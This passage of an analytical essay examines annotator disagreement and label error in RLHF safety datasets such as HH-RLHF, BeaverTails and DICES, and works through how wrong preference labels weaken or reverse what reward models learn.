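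Having the same people rate the same prompts again a few weeks later would help. If the high-ratio annotators changed their scores much more than the others, the filter would be removing noise. PluriHarms doesn't include this data because everyone rated each prompt once. Even checking whether the high-ratio annotators were the ones who had trouble with the reactor wording would be useful, but the paper doesn't report such a check. So far, the ratio shows that permissive people spread their scores differently, but it falls well short of showing that they contradict themselves. Whether filtering on it would improve a reward model is an open question, as Ghafouri and colleagues say.

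Differences in permissiveness are mainly a problem for absolute labels, like the safe-or-unsafe ones in BeaverTails, while real self-contradiction damages comparisons as well. If a permissive annotator scores two replies 20 and 40 for harmfulness, and a strict one scores them 60 and 80, both will pick the second reply as more harmful, so their harmlessness labels on the preference pair are identical. With a cut-off at 50, though, the permissive annotator calls both replies safe and the strict one calls both unsafe. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that choosing between two concrete outputs is sometimes easier than rating something abstract, so their figures shouldn't be carried over to preference pairs directly.

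Properly measuring how often annotators contradict themselves is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each annotator 5 to 8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, until each person has 15 to 20 repeats. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. About 20 workers produced most of the HH-RLHF comparisons, so a few hundred repeats would have been enough to estimate how consistent each of them was.

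Repeats have a blind spot, however. Someone who always marks the ruder reply when the question was about danger will pass every retest.

### A hundred opinions on one conversation

Distinguishing steady disagreement from mistakes requires many people to judge the same item. The usual three to five raters are too few, since a single dissenter among five could reflect the view of a 20% minority or a mistake by one tired person.

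Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited far more raters for *DICES Dataset*, which uses conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. In one part, 123 raters in the United States judged the last reply in each of 350 conversations. The team aimed to balance these raters across age and ethnic groups. A second part has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in India and the United States.

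Each of the 123 raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a single "yes" counted as rating the conversation unsafe. The researchers discarded 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Of the ratings from the remaining 104, just over 60% were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

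These conversations also have a label from a trust-and-safety expert, which five other experts checked. The expert label differed from the crowd majority on 34% of the conversations. Only the expert said "unsafe" in 30% of all conversations, and only the crowd majority did in 4%.

Choosing between an expert's label and the majority's therefore means choosing how strict the model should be. But some of the gap between them may come from the voting rule, because a conversation that 50 of 104 raters call unsafe still counts as safe. A developer who took unsafe votes from 40% of raters as a warning would probably agree with the experts more often.

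The size of the panel doesn't explain why people differed. Aroyo and colleagues found that levels of agreement varied between ethnic groups, and on one measure Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did. They also say that more work is needed to distinguish sincere differences in belief from rater error, bad task design and poor items. Removing the 19 worst raters was a first step, but a rater who seems conscientious can still misread a question.

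PluriHarms gives better evidence that part of the spread is stable. Li and colleagues showed a language model, GPT-4.1, 100 of one person's ratings and had it predict that person's ratings of 50 other prompts. The average error was 0.196 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they gave it the crowd's average ratings instead, the error was about 0.25. Pure noise in one set of ratings would not help predict another, so something in each person's ratings is consistent across prompts. It could be a moral outlook or just a habit of using the upper end of the scale. An error of 0.196 also leaves much unexplained.

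Knowing who the raters are helps predict their judgments much less than having their past ratings. In PluriHarms, even combinations of personal traits explained only 6.9% of the variation in ratings, while the content of the prompts explained 27%. A developer who recruits a balanced panel will capture some differences of opinion but can't assume that age, sex and politics stand in for them.

### Slips, unclear rules and different values

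Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that each source of disagreement needs its own remedy. A majority vote treats all the sources alike. Annotator errors call for training and checks. A vague policy calls for clearer wording; a ban on "offensive language", for example, doesn't settle whether a history lesson may quote a slur. Where annotators' values differ, the developer has to decide whose values count.

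Asking annotators for their reasons is expensive, and people often misreport how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues therefore used each annotator's labels to infer the rules they follow. They collected 483 safety-related concepts, such as ammunition, from BeaverTails texts, and used an embedding model (which turns text into numbers that reflect its meaning) to mark about ten concepts as present in each text. A simple model then learned which concepts lead each annotator to label a text "unsafe". When the annotators were language models, it predicted their verdicts more than 80% of the time.

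This method can find errors that a retest misses. If one annotator's verdicts depend on the weapons that users mention, while everyone else's depend on what the assistant says about them, that annotator may be labelling the user's messages instead of the assistant's. Oesterling and colleagues applied the method to DICES and report finding both misread instructions and systematic differences between demographic groups. But a learned rule shows only that an annotator weighs something differently, so someone still has to judge whether the annotator misread the instructions or holds a different view. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement caused by vague rules is often hard to separate from disagreement over values, because clarifying a labelling rule usually means taking a side.

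*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a simpler rule to separate disagreement from error in preference pairs. If two annotators both rank the chosen response higher, but one grades the pair "good" and "normal" and the other "good" and "bad", the paper counts this as legitimate disagreement. It treats labels that contradict the order of the pair as errors. This is convenient for training, but it means that when a careful minority prefers the other response, their labels are errors by definition.

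### What to store after a 6–4 vote

Suppose a user asks for a joke about their own religion. One response tells a mild joke about long sermons, and the other declines and offers a joke about the weather. Ten annotators choose the less harmful response. Six pick the refusal, and four pick the joke because they find it insulting to treat a religion as unmentionable.

| Approach | Label after a 6–4 vote | Label after a 10–0 vote |
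|---|---|---|
| Majority | Refusal chosen | Refusal chosen |
| Expert | Whichever response the policy favours, perhaps the joke | The same as after 6–4 |
| Vote shares | Refusal 0.6, joke 0.4 | Refusal 1.0, joke 0.0 |
| Individual votes | Ten choices, each with an annotator code | Ten identical choices |

A single label is useful because the model has to either tell the joke or decline, and because a developer with a written policy wants to know what the policy implies, whatever the annotators think. Some of the spread is also just noise, like the three scores for "Hello", and voting is good at removing it. If five independent annotators are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 84% of the time.

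Popular vote is also a poor way to settle safety questions, such as whether a chemistry answer is dangerous, because a rare danger may be visible only to people who know the field. In DICES, most of the crowd passed conversations that experts had marked as unsafe.

The calculation about voting works only if errors are independent and most people are right. If a vague instruction misleads five annotators so that each is right only 40% of the time, their majority vote is right just 32% of the time, which is worse than asking one person. Expert labels avoid the crowd's mistakes, but experts still disagree. In safety testing of AI for mental health, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) traces the disagreement among expert raters to their professional frameworks, so choosing an expert also means choosing a framework.

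Those who favor keeping the full spread of votes point out that a majority label records a 6–4 vote the same way as a 10–0 vote. A reward model trained on that label learns to prefer the refusal as if all ten annotators had chosen it, whereas training on vote shares could teach it a smaller difference in score. If the four dissenters belong mostly to the religion in question, the majority label also hides that the people most affected disagreed.

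Ten votes are also a small sample, so the single label can depend partly on who happened to be working that day. If 60% of all possible annotators favoured the refusal, a majority of a new panel of ten would favour it only 63% of the time. The panel would tie 20% of the time and favour the joke 17% of the time.

Vote shares count mistakes as opinions. If ten annotators split 6–4 but two of the four dissenters clicked the wrong button, the real split was 8–2, and storing 0.6 preserves the error. Ghafouri and colleagues criticize much of the work on diverse preferences for assuming that every response expresses a preference. Asking the same annotators again would help identify which of the four votes to trust.

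It is best to store each annotator's vote. Anyone can later use the votes to compute a majority or vote shares, drop an annotator who fails a retest, or add an expert's verdict, but nobody can recover the votes from a majority label. Where a written policy clearly decides the case, the developer can still train on the policy's answer. The obstacle is cost, since ten votes per pair take ten times as much labelling as one, and HH-RLHF has only one vote per pair.

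## Estimating how many labels are wrong

No verified set of correct labels exists for HH-RLHF, so researchers estimate how many of its labels are wrong by comparing them with something else, such as a second person's label, the labels on similar texts, or a trained model's scores. Published estimates range from about 5% to 39%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what each team used for comparison.

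### What agreement between annotators implies

The simplest check is to have two people label the same pair. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) puts agreement in preference labelling at about 60 to 70%, and reports that OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. That is low, since two people guessing would agree half the time. Agreement is similar in newer data. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) had a language model judge 155,577 pairs from Arena, where people compare chatbot answers of all kinds, and the model picked the same response as the human on 68.12% of them.

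A disagreement rate of 27.4% doesn't mean that 27.4% of labels are wrong. When two people disagree about a pair, only one of them has made a mistake, and when they agree, they may both be wrong. Suppose that each picks the wrong response with probability e, independently of the other. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate A is

A = (1 − e)² + e²

which gives e = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2 if people are right more often than not. For InstructGPT, 2A − 1 is 0.452, its square root is 0.672, and e is 0.164. Each labeller would be wrong on about 16% of pairs. Out of 100 pairs, both would be right on 70, both wrong on 3, and they would split on 27.

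| Labels compared | Agreement | Implied error per labeller |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, safe or unsafe | 81.68% | 10% |
| InstructGPT, general preference | 72.6% | 16% |
| Arena, person and language model | 68.12% | 20% |
| HH-RLHF, researcher and crowdworker | 63% | 25% |
| BeaverTails, harmlessness ranking | 60.91% | 27% |

The last column depends on assumptions that often fail. The most damaging failure occurs when both annotators apply the same wrong criterion, because the formula then counts most of the resulting agreement as evidence of accuracy. Training annotators together can raise agreement this way without improving the labels.

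The two labellers may also differ in skill. With error rates e₁ and e₂, the formula becomes (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂) = 2A − 1. If Anthropic's researchers never made a mistake, the crowdworkers' error rate would be 37%. If the researchers were only as good as the crowdworkers, it would be 25%. Any rate between these two is also consistent with the 63% agreement. That agreement figure has a margin of error of about 5 points because it comes from about 320 examples.

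Finally, some pairs are much harder than others. If everyone labels 45% of pairs correctly and flips a coin on the other 55%, agreement is again about 72.6%. The average error rate is then 27% if each hard pair has a right answer that people can't see, or zero if the hard pairs have no right answer. So the InstructGPT figure fits an error rate of 16%, 27% or zero, depending on what one believes about the hard pairs.

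### Comparing a label with those of similar texts

Most preference datasets have only one label per item, so agreement between annotators can't be measured. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses similar texts in place of a second annotator. If nine of ten near-identical questions about picking locks have answers labelled "unsafe" and the other has an answer labelled "safe", the "safe" label is suspect. The paper's software, Docta, found and changed an average of 6.16% of the labels in 11 datasets.

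Seven of the 11 are different labels, such as "threat" and "insult", on one collection of about two million online comments. The other four come from the harmless part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, BeaverTails, and an early release of PKU-SafeRLHF. In all 11, the label marks whether a single text is harmful, not which of two responses is worse, so 6.16% is not a flip rate for preference pairs.

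The method starts from a noise transition matrix, a table of how often each true label turns into each recorded label. This is the one that Zhu and colleagues estimated for BeaverTails:

| | Recorded as safe | Recorded as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Truly safe | 84.6% | 15.4% |
| Truly unsafe | 11.1% | 88.9% |

Perfect labels would put 100% in the top left and bottom right cells. Since nobody knows which texts are truly safe, the software has to work the table out from the recorded labels alone:

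1. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and the software finds the two other texts whose vectors are most similar.
2. It assumes that all three texts have the same true label. Their recorded labels then work like three annotators' verdicts on one text.
3. It counts how often each combination of labels occurs among one, two and three neighbouring texts.
4. It searches for the matrix that comes closest to reproducing those counts.

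With two classes, three of the counts are enough. Let p be the share of texts that are truly safe, a the chance that a safe text gets the label "unsafe", and b the chance that an unsafe text gets the label "safe". Then

P(one label is "safe") = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b
P(two neighbours are both "safe") = p(1 − a)² + (1 − p)b²
P(all three are "safe") = p(1 − a)³ + (1 − p)b³

If the counts are 55%, 42.5% and 36.85%, the solution is p = 0.5, a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, so 15% of all labels are wrong. A mirror-image solution swaps the two classes, but it would make most labels wrong. The third label lets the method separate the two directions of error, which a single agreement rate can't do.

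To identify the wrong labels, the software then scores each label by how well it matches the labels of neighbouring texts. It uses Bayes' rule to calculate how many of the lowest-scoring labels to flag. In the example, 55% of texts are labelled "safe", but only 45% are both labelled "safe" and truly safe. So 45/55, or 82%, of the "safe" labels are correct, and the software flags the 18% with the lowest scores.

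| Dataset | Truly harmless, recorded as harmful | Truly harmful, recorded as harmless | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 15.4% | 11.1% | 6.96% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (early release) | 12.5% | 10.7% | 4.46% |
| Anthropic red-teaming | 17.4% | 18.7% | 12.36% |
| HH-RLHF, harmless part | 49.8% | 50.2% | 15.11% |

The last column is lower than the other two in every row. For any mix of safe and unsafe texts in BeaverTails, the matrix implies an overall error rate between 11.1% and 15.4%, yet the software changed only 6.96% of the labels. Zhu and colleagues describe the cleaning as conservative. The well-known 6.16% is therefore the share of labels the software changed, and their matrices suggest error rates about twice as high or more.

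The two Anthropic rows mostly reflect how Zhu and colleagues prepared the data. For HH-RLHF, they split each preference pair and labelled the chosen response "harmless" and the rejected one "harmful". But the chosen response was only judged less harmful than the other, so when both are harmful, it gets a false "harmless" label. The resulting matrix is what coin-flip labels would give, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the split. We can therefore learn very little about the crowdworkers from the 15.11%.

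For the red-teaming data, they split conversations into single exchanges and gave each one the label of the whole conversation. In one exchange labeled "harmful", the user wants help with a plan and the assistant only asks what kind of help, so the harmful part presumably came later in the conversation. The dataset also contains real errors. *The Importance of Human-Labeled Data in the Era of LLMs* (Liu, 2023) shows a transcript that gives steps for making a Molotov cocktail but is rated "rarely harmful".

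Zhu and colleagues also ran the method on intact HH-RLHF pairs. They joined the two conversations in each pair into one text and labelled it by whether the second was more harmful. The software flagged 5.4% of the pairs, and some of the flagged labels are clearly wrong. When a user asked about spying on Airbnb guests with cameras, the original label marked the reply "Wouldn't that be illegal and immoral?" as more harmful than a reply about possibly needing police permission.

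The 5.4% is still weak evidence about the total, because the assumption that neighbours have the same correct label is much less plausible for pairs. Two pairs about burglary will have similar vectors because they share a topic, but the worse response may come first in one and second in the other. Swapping the two conversations in a pair reverses the correct label without changing the topic.

### Checking the flagged labels by hand

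The largest human check covers the toxicity labels on the online comments. In-house annotators re-read 1,000 comments that the software had flagged and 1,000 random comments that it hadn't flagged. They judged the original label wrong on 415 of the flagged comments and 189 of the unflagged ones. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the software detects 68.7% of errors (415 of 604).

That rate doesn't carry over to the full dataset. Half of the sample consisted of flagged comments, but the software flags under 5% of all comments. Weighting the two groups by their real sizes gives

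flagged and wrong: 4.82% × 0.415 = 2.0% of all labels
not flagged but wrong: 95.18% × 0.189 = 18.0% of all labels

About 20% of the toxicity labels are wrong by the annotators' standard, and the software finds only a tenth of them. Changing every flagged label automatically would add more errors than it fixed by that standard, since the original label was right on 585 of the 1,000 flagged comments. The software is more useful for choosing which comments a person should check, because someone who reads flagged comments will find errors about twice as fast as someone who reads unflagged comments at random. Zhu and colleagues claim a much larger saving of about 90% of the human effort, but their calculation assumes that only 3% of comments are wrongly labelled non-toxic.

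A smaller check gave much more favourable results. The team drew 200 items each from the comments, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, and one annotator decided the correct labels after reading answers and explanations from two versions of ChatGPT. The original labels were right 91.01%, 89.33% and 91.51% of the time, and the cleaned ones 95.26%, 95.88% and 96.63%. Accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF rose by 5.12 points, although the software changed only 4.46% of the labels in the whole dataset. Chance can produce this in a small sample, so the size of the improvement isn't reliable. This check also found 9% of the original toxicity labels wrong, while the other found about 20%. The two checks used different judges, and only in this one was ChatGPT's output read first.

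The evidence is more consistent for the safety labels in BeaverTails. The agreement rate implies an error of about 10%, the small human check gives 10.7%, and the transition matrix gives 11 to 15%. These methods have different weaknesses, so it is fairly safe to say that at least one in ten of these labels is wrong.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether cleaning the labels helps a classifier. They trained Llama 2, an open language model, to pick the more harmful conversation in HH-RLHF pairs. Its accuracy was 63.74% with the original labels and 70.32% with the cleaned ones. However, they tested each version on the same kind of labels it was trained on, so part of the gain may come from an easier test. On pairs whose labels the software had left unchanged, accuracy rose only from 70.16% to 72.21%. This comparison is fairer, but it leaves out every pair on which the software and the crowdworkers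 disagreed. In the same kind of test on BeaverTails, the accuracy of BERT, a small older model, rose by 0.4 points.

### Pairs that a reward model still gets wrong after training

A reward model that has trained on a preference pair should score the chosen response higher. When it doesn't, one possible reason is that the label contradicts what the model has learned from the other pairs. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, call the share of such pairs alignment resistance:

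alignment resistance = 1 − (share of pairs in which r_chosen > r_rejected)

This is one minus the reward model's accuracy, calculated on its own training labels rather than on held-out test pairs. The team took two public reward models with 435 million parameters each. One had trained on three datasets about the general quality of answers and summaries, and the other had trained on those three plus HH-RLHF. Both then scored all 160,800 pairs in the HH-RLHF training set. The first model agreed with the human label on 57% of pairs and the second on 74%, so alignment resistance was 26%. (The paper's abstract seems to restrict the 26% to pairs on which a language model disagreed with the human label, but the main text calculates it over all pairs.)

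Revel and colleagues wanted to find out whether the labels or the reward model were wrong. They had GPT-4-turbo mark whether each response was helpful and whether it was harmless, then derived a preference from those marks.

| Model without HH-RLHF | Model with HH-RLHF | Share of pairs | GPT-4-turbo sides with the human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with label | Agrees | 48% | 86% |
| Disagrees | Agrees | 26% | 74% |
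| Agrees | Disagrees | 8% | 47% |
| Disagrees | Disagrees | 18% | 34% |

In the last row, GPT-4-turbo's preference differs from the human label about two-thirds of the time, which suggests that many of these labels are wrong. The team also found that the reward model's preference was more likely to differ from the label when the rejected response was harmless or eloquent, or when the chosen one was sexually explicit or manipulative. One would expect this pattern if crowdworkers had clicked on the wrong response.

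But GPT-4-turbo rated the two responses as equal in 73% of the pairs, so the percentages in the last column can only describe the other 27%. Its preferences also depend on how the team combined the marks for helpfulness and harmlessness. The paper says that helpfulness takes priority, but gives an example in which the less helpful, less harmful response wins. On harmlessness pairs, putting helpfulness first would reverse many correct labels. Two models can also share a bias, such as one toward polished prose, as Revel and colleagues recognise when they warn about circularity.

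Alignment resistance can underestimate or overestimate the true error rate. A reward model may memorise a wrong label, in which case the pair counts as correctly labelled. Or the model may be too small to learn why a correct label is correct, in which case the pair counts as mislabelled. Revel and colleagues report even higher resistance on two of the other training datasets, 49% for web answers and 66% for summaries. A model that disagrees with 66% of its labels does worse than random guessing, so either that figure is a mistake or the measure reflects much besides wrong labels.

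Wording also affects agreement with the labels. When the team had another language model rephrase a random 1% of the HH-RLHF pairs without changing their meaning, agreement fell from 74% to 71%. The human preferences presumably hadn't changed, so some pairs must have scores so close that a change of tone reverses their order.

Using several models makes the estimate less dependent on any one of them but changes it little. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, and the models' average score favoured the rejected response in about 25% of the training pairs. Accuracy on held-out pairs is an even poorer guide to the number of wrong labels. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), a reward model's accuracy on HH-RLHF stayed above 61% after the researchers randomly swapped up to 30% of the labels.

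### Why the estimates are so far apart

| Estimate for HH-RLHF | Result | What it covers | What the label is compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher agreement | 37% disagreement, or 25–37% wrong | About 320 test examples | Researchers' own choices |
| Docta, split pairs | 15.11% | Single responses from the harmless part | Labels on similar texts |
| Docta, intact pairs | 5.4% | Pairs from the harmless part | Labels on similar pairs |
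| Alignment resistance | 26% | All training pairs, helpful and harmless | Scores of a model trained on the same labels |

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives the highest estimate, a noise ratio of 38.97% for HH-RLHF, but estimates only 1.44% for PKU-SafeRLHF. The HH-RLHF ratio is a share of 321,600 items, exactly twice the number of training pairs, so each item may be a single response. The PKU-SafeRLHF ratio is less than a third of the share that Docta changed in the early release of that dataset.

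Some of these numbers measure different things. The 26% alignment resistance figure covers all of HH-RLHF, but only about a quarter of those pairs have harmlessness labels. A crowdworker who chose the less helpful of two recipes adds to that figure but doesn't affect what a safety reward model learns about harm. Chehbouni and colleagues judged 43.7% of chosen responses harmful, but that isn't a count of wrong labels, so it doesn't belong in the table.

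The estimate also depends on the criterion for calling a label wrong. In an example from Liu, four of six reviewers call an answer toxic, and the other two labels are errors only if the majority defines the truth. Automatic estimates depend on the criterion too. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compares several rules, including one that calls a label incorrect when a majority of six public reward models disagree with it, and another that requires all six to disagree. Suppose that 20% of labels are wrong and that each model, independently of the others, correctly judges whether a label is wrong 80% of the time. The majority rule would then flag 19% of labels as wrong, and the unanimous rule 5%.

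Near-ties are probably the main cause of the spread. HH-RLHF contains many of them, judging by GPT-4-turbo's 73%. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) is further evidence, since its small preference classifier made most of its errors on HH-RLHF where the two responses had similar lengths and the choice was most subjective. In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs, 40 have a clear answer and 60 are near-ties. The workers get 5% of the clear pairs wrong and choose at random on the rest.

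| How someone measures the error | Result |
|---|---|
| A careful judge who may answer "no difference", as a share of all pairs | 2% |
| The same judge, as a share of the clear pairs only | 5% |
| Two workers' agreement (66%), put through the formula | 22% |
| A careful judge who must always choose | 32% |

All four results are correctly calculated for the same labels, yet they cover most of the published range. A judge who must always choose will disagree with about half of the random labels on near-ties, and each disagreement counts as an error.

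For a safety reward model, errors on clear pairs matter most, because a wrong label there can rank bomb-making instructions above a refusal. None of the figures for HH-RLHF measures these errors separately. To estimate them directly, several careful annotators would need to relabel a random sample of the harmlessness data, with a written definition of harm and the option to answer "no difference". If they found 1,000 clear pairs and 5% of the original labels on those pairs were wrong, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points.

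## What wrong labels do to a reward model

Each label moves a reward model's scores a little during training. A wrong label moves them in the wrong direction, often further than a correct label would have moved them. The lasting damage depends on how many labels are wrong and whether the errors are concentrated in one kind of prompt.

### The pull of a single label

Training changes the scores in proportion to the slope of the loss −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The slope is −(1 − σ(Δ)), so each label pushes the chosen score up relative to the rejected one in proportion to 1 − σ(Δ), which is one minus the probability the model gave to that label.

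Suppose a user asks how to steal a car, and the reward model scores a refusal 1 point above a response that gives instructions. If the label correctly marks the refusal as chosen, Δ is 1 and the push is 1 − 0.731 = 0.269. If the worker clicked on the wrong response, Δ is −1 and the push is 0.731 in favour of the instructions, which is 2.7 times as large as the push from the correct label.

This ratio is e^gap, so it grows quickly as the model becomes more confident. At a gap of 2.20, a wrong label's gradient is 9 times as large as a correct label's, and at a gap of 4 it is about 55 times as large. Once a reward model has learned a clear distinction, labels that confirm it barely change the model, so a few wrong labels can undo many correct ones. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same factor appears in DPO, where it acts directly on the policy's probabilities.

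When a share p of the labels on many similar pairs is wrong, the correct labels widen the gap between the two scores and the wrong labels narrow it. The gap stops changing when p × σ(gap) equals (1 − p) × (1 − σ(gap)), which happens when σ(gap) = 1 − p. With 30% wrong labels, that is a gap of 0.85. Training does not widen the gap further, even if every careful annotator would prefer the refusal.

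### Random flips shrink the gap but keep the order

Careful annotators don't always agree, so let q be the share of them who would choose the refusal. If each label then flips with probability p, whatever the pair contains, the refusal wins in the recorded data with probability

q′ = (1 − p)q + p(1 − q) = p + (1 − 2p)q

The first term counts votes for the refusal that survived, and the second counts votes for the instructions that flipped. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

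q′ − ½ = (1 − 2p)(q − ½)

As long as p is below one half, 1 − 2p is positive, so a response that most careful annotators prefer still wins most of the recorded comparisons. For example, if careful annotators prefer a response 90% of the time (q = 0.9) and 30% of labels are flipped (p = 0.3), the response wins 66% of the recorded comparisons (q′ = 0.66). The reward model still ranks the two responses in the same order, but the fitted score gap between them falls from log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to log(0.66/0.34) = 0.66.

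When the flip rate is above one half, the order reverses, and the data alone aren't enough to detect this. A flip rate of 70% with the opposite preferences produces the same labels as a flip rate of 30% with the real ones. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026), which uses the same formula in materials science, notes that the rate is therefore identifiable only below one half.

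Flips don't shrink all gaps equally. These are the gaps that a reward model would learn with unlimited data and 30% random flips:

| Careful annotators who prefer the refusal | Gap with correct labels | Wins in the flipped data | Gap with 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 54.0% | 0.16 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 60.0% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 66.0% | 0.66 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 69.6% | 0.83 |

The gap in the last row is about four times the gap in the second when the labels are correct, but only twice as large when some are flipped. A safety reward model trained on data with flipped labels would still score a refusal above a recipe for poison, but the gap would be closer to that between a polite reply and a slightly rude one.

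The size of the reward gap matters in reinforcement learning, which balances the reward against a penalty, weighted by λ, for drifting from the starting policy. With λ = 1, a gap of 2.20 in favor of refusing makes the best policy's odds of refusing 9 times the starting policy's, while a gap of 0.66 makes them 1.9 times as high. A developer could lower λ to strengthen the reward's effect, but that would amplify small reward differences along with large ones.

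Random flips also break the Bradley-Terry assumption slightly. Suppose response A should score 2.20 above B, and B 2.20 above C. After 30% of the labels are flipped, the comparisons of A with B and of B with C each imply a gap of 0.66, so A should be 1.33 above C. But the direct comparisons of A with C imply a gap of only 0.82. No set of scores fits all three gaps, so training produces a compromise between them.

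A reward model also needs enough data to learn the right order reliably. If it is trained on only five similar pairs and q is 0.9, there is a 99% chance that most of the five labels are right. At q′ = 0.66, that chance falls to 78%. For pairs that are already close, if 30% of labels are flipped, a developer needs roughly six times as many labels to establish the order with the same certainty.

### When errors gather in one kind of prompt

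Real annotators' error rates vary, so Xu and colleagues estimate a separate flip rate p for each pair from features such as the length of the responses and the difference between their scores. The formula stays the same, but p can now exceed one half for some pairs even if it is low on average.

A varying flip rate isn't necessarily worse. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates annotators who make more mistakes when the choice is close, although its labels compare the strength of two preferences rather than the quality of two responses. If the same error model applied to ordinary labels, the probability of a correct label would be σ(gap/τ), where a larger τ means more mistakes. The reward model would then learn gap/τ, which would shrink every gap by the same factor and leave the order of responses unchanged.

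Label errors become a problem when most of the labels on a recognisable kind of prompt are wrong. For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 harmlessness pairs, 100 of which concern doses of medicine. In each of those 100, one reply politely recommends a dangerous dose and the other curtly refuses. The workers judge manners instead of danger, so they choose the polite reply in 70 of them. They mislabel only 5% of the other 900 pairs. This example assumes that careful annotators would all agree on the right label, and that the reward model learns the majority label for each kind of prompt.

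| | Medicine pairs | Other pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 70% | 5% | 11.5% |
| Learned gap in favour of the safer reply | −0.85 | 2.94 | – |
| Accuracy against correct labels | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Accuracy against the workers' labels | 70% | 95% | 92.5% |

If the same 11.5% of errors were spread randomly, the reward model would score the safer reply higher everywhere, by 2.04. Here it scores the dangerous dose higher every time, yet its average accuracy of 90% would not alarm anyone. On a test set labelled by these workers, it would also appear more accurate than a perfect model, which would get 88.5%.

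*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* makes the same point with a general formula. If a text's label is wrong with probability ρ, its expected loss is (1 − ρ) times the loss on the right label plus ρ times the loss on the wrong one. When ρ is large, training mostly fits the wrong label, even if the rest of the dataset is clean.

Some evidence suggests that the errors in HH-RLHF are concentrated in pairs that can be identified. Wang and colleagues sorted its training pairs by the average score gap between the preferred and rejected responses across their ten reward models, then trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. Training on the two tenths with the lowest gaps lowered validation accuracy. The next two tenths produced an accuracy of about 50%, and the remaining six improved it considerably. In one low-gap pair, a user asks how to study for a test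 efficiently, and "That's a tough one" is labeled as better than a paragraph of sensible advice.

This sorting is partly circular because the ten reward models had learned from the same labels, so the pairs with the lowest gaps are by construction the ones whose labels contradict the rest. As a more independent check, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the validation pairs. It agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest gaps, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest. So the lowest group probably contains many wrong labels. But HH-RLHF mixes helpfulness and harmlessness labels, and some of these pairs may have correct harmlessness labels that contradict what the models learned from the more numerous helpfulness labels.

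### Flipping labels on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of random errors by flipping a known share of the labels, training a reward model on the result and testing it on unaltered labels. Shen and colleagues did this in 2024 with four language models, all now old, of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They used HH-RLHF, a PKU-SafeRLHF release of about 30,000 examples, and two general datasets, UltraFeedback (labelled by language models) and LMSYS (people's votes on chatbot answers). The table shows the percentage of its peak accuracy that each reward model kept with 30% of the training labels flipped.

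| Training data | OPT-350M | TinyLlama-1B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6 | 90.1 | 78.9 | 92.7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6 | 94.4 | 84.9 | 90.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0 | 95.4 | 93.3 | 93.6 |
| LMSYS | 94.9 | 95.4 | 94.6 | 92.4 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that reward models are unaffected until 30–40% of the labels are flipped. They also report that safety results on RewardBench didn't change much until 40% were flipped.

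The table understates the damage because it gives accuracy as a percentage of the peak, and random guessing already scores 50%. If the peak is 70%, guessing would retain 71% of it. Shen and colleagues show the peaks only in a graph, but the peak for HH-RLHF is probably no higher than about 70%, the top of the range that the RewardBench team gave for test sets of this kind. At that peak, Llama2-7B would have fallen to about 55% accuracy and lost roughly three-quarters of its lead over guessing. With a lower peak, its accuracy would be even closer to 50%.

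By the same calculation, OPT-350M would fall from 70% to 62%, a milder drop that still removes two-fifths of its lead over chance. Llama2-7B-chat did best on HH-RLHF, but its developers had already trained it on part of that dataset, so it had probably learned something from the unflipped labels before the experiment began. The 78.9% figure is out of line with the other three models and may partly reflect an unlucky training run. I take the table as evidence that random flips rarely reverse what a reward model learns but can still reduce its accuracy considerably.

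HH-RLHF would end up with more wrong labels than a cleaner dataset after the same random flips, because many of its labels were already wrong. If a share e of the labels is wrong and a further share p is flipped at random, the signal is multiplied by (1 − 2e)(1 − 2p). Anthropic's agreement figure implies a 25% error rate for HH-RLHF, so flipping 30% of its labels would bring the error rate to 40%. The same flips would bring a dataset with 5% errors to 32%.

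### Lower confidence and better calibration

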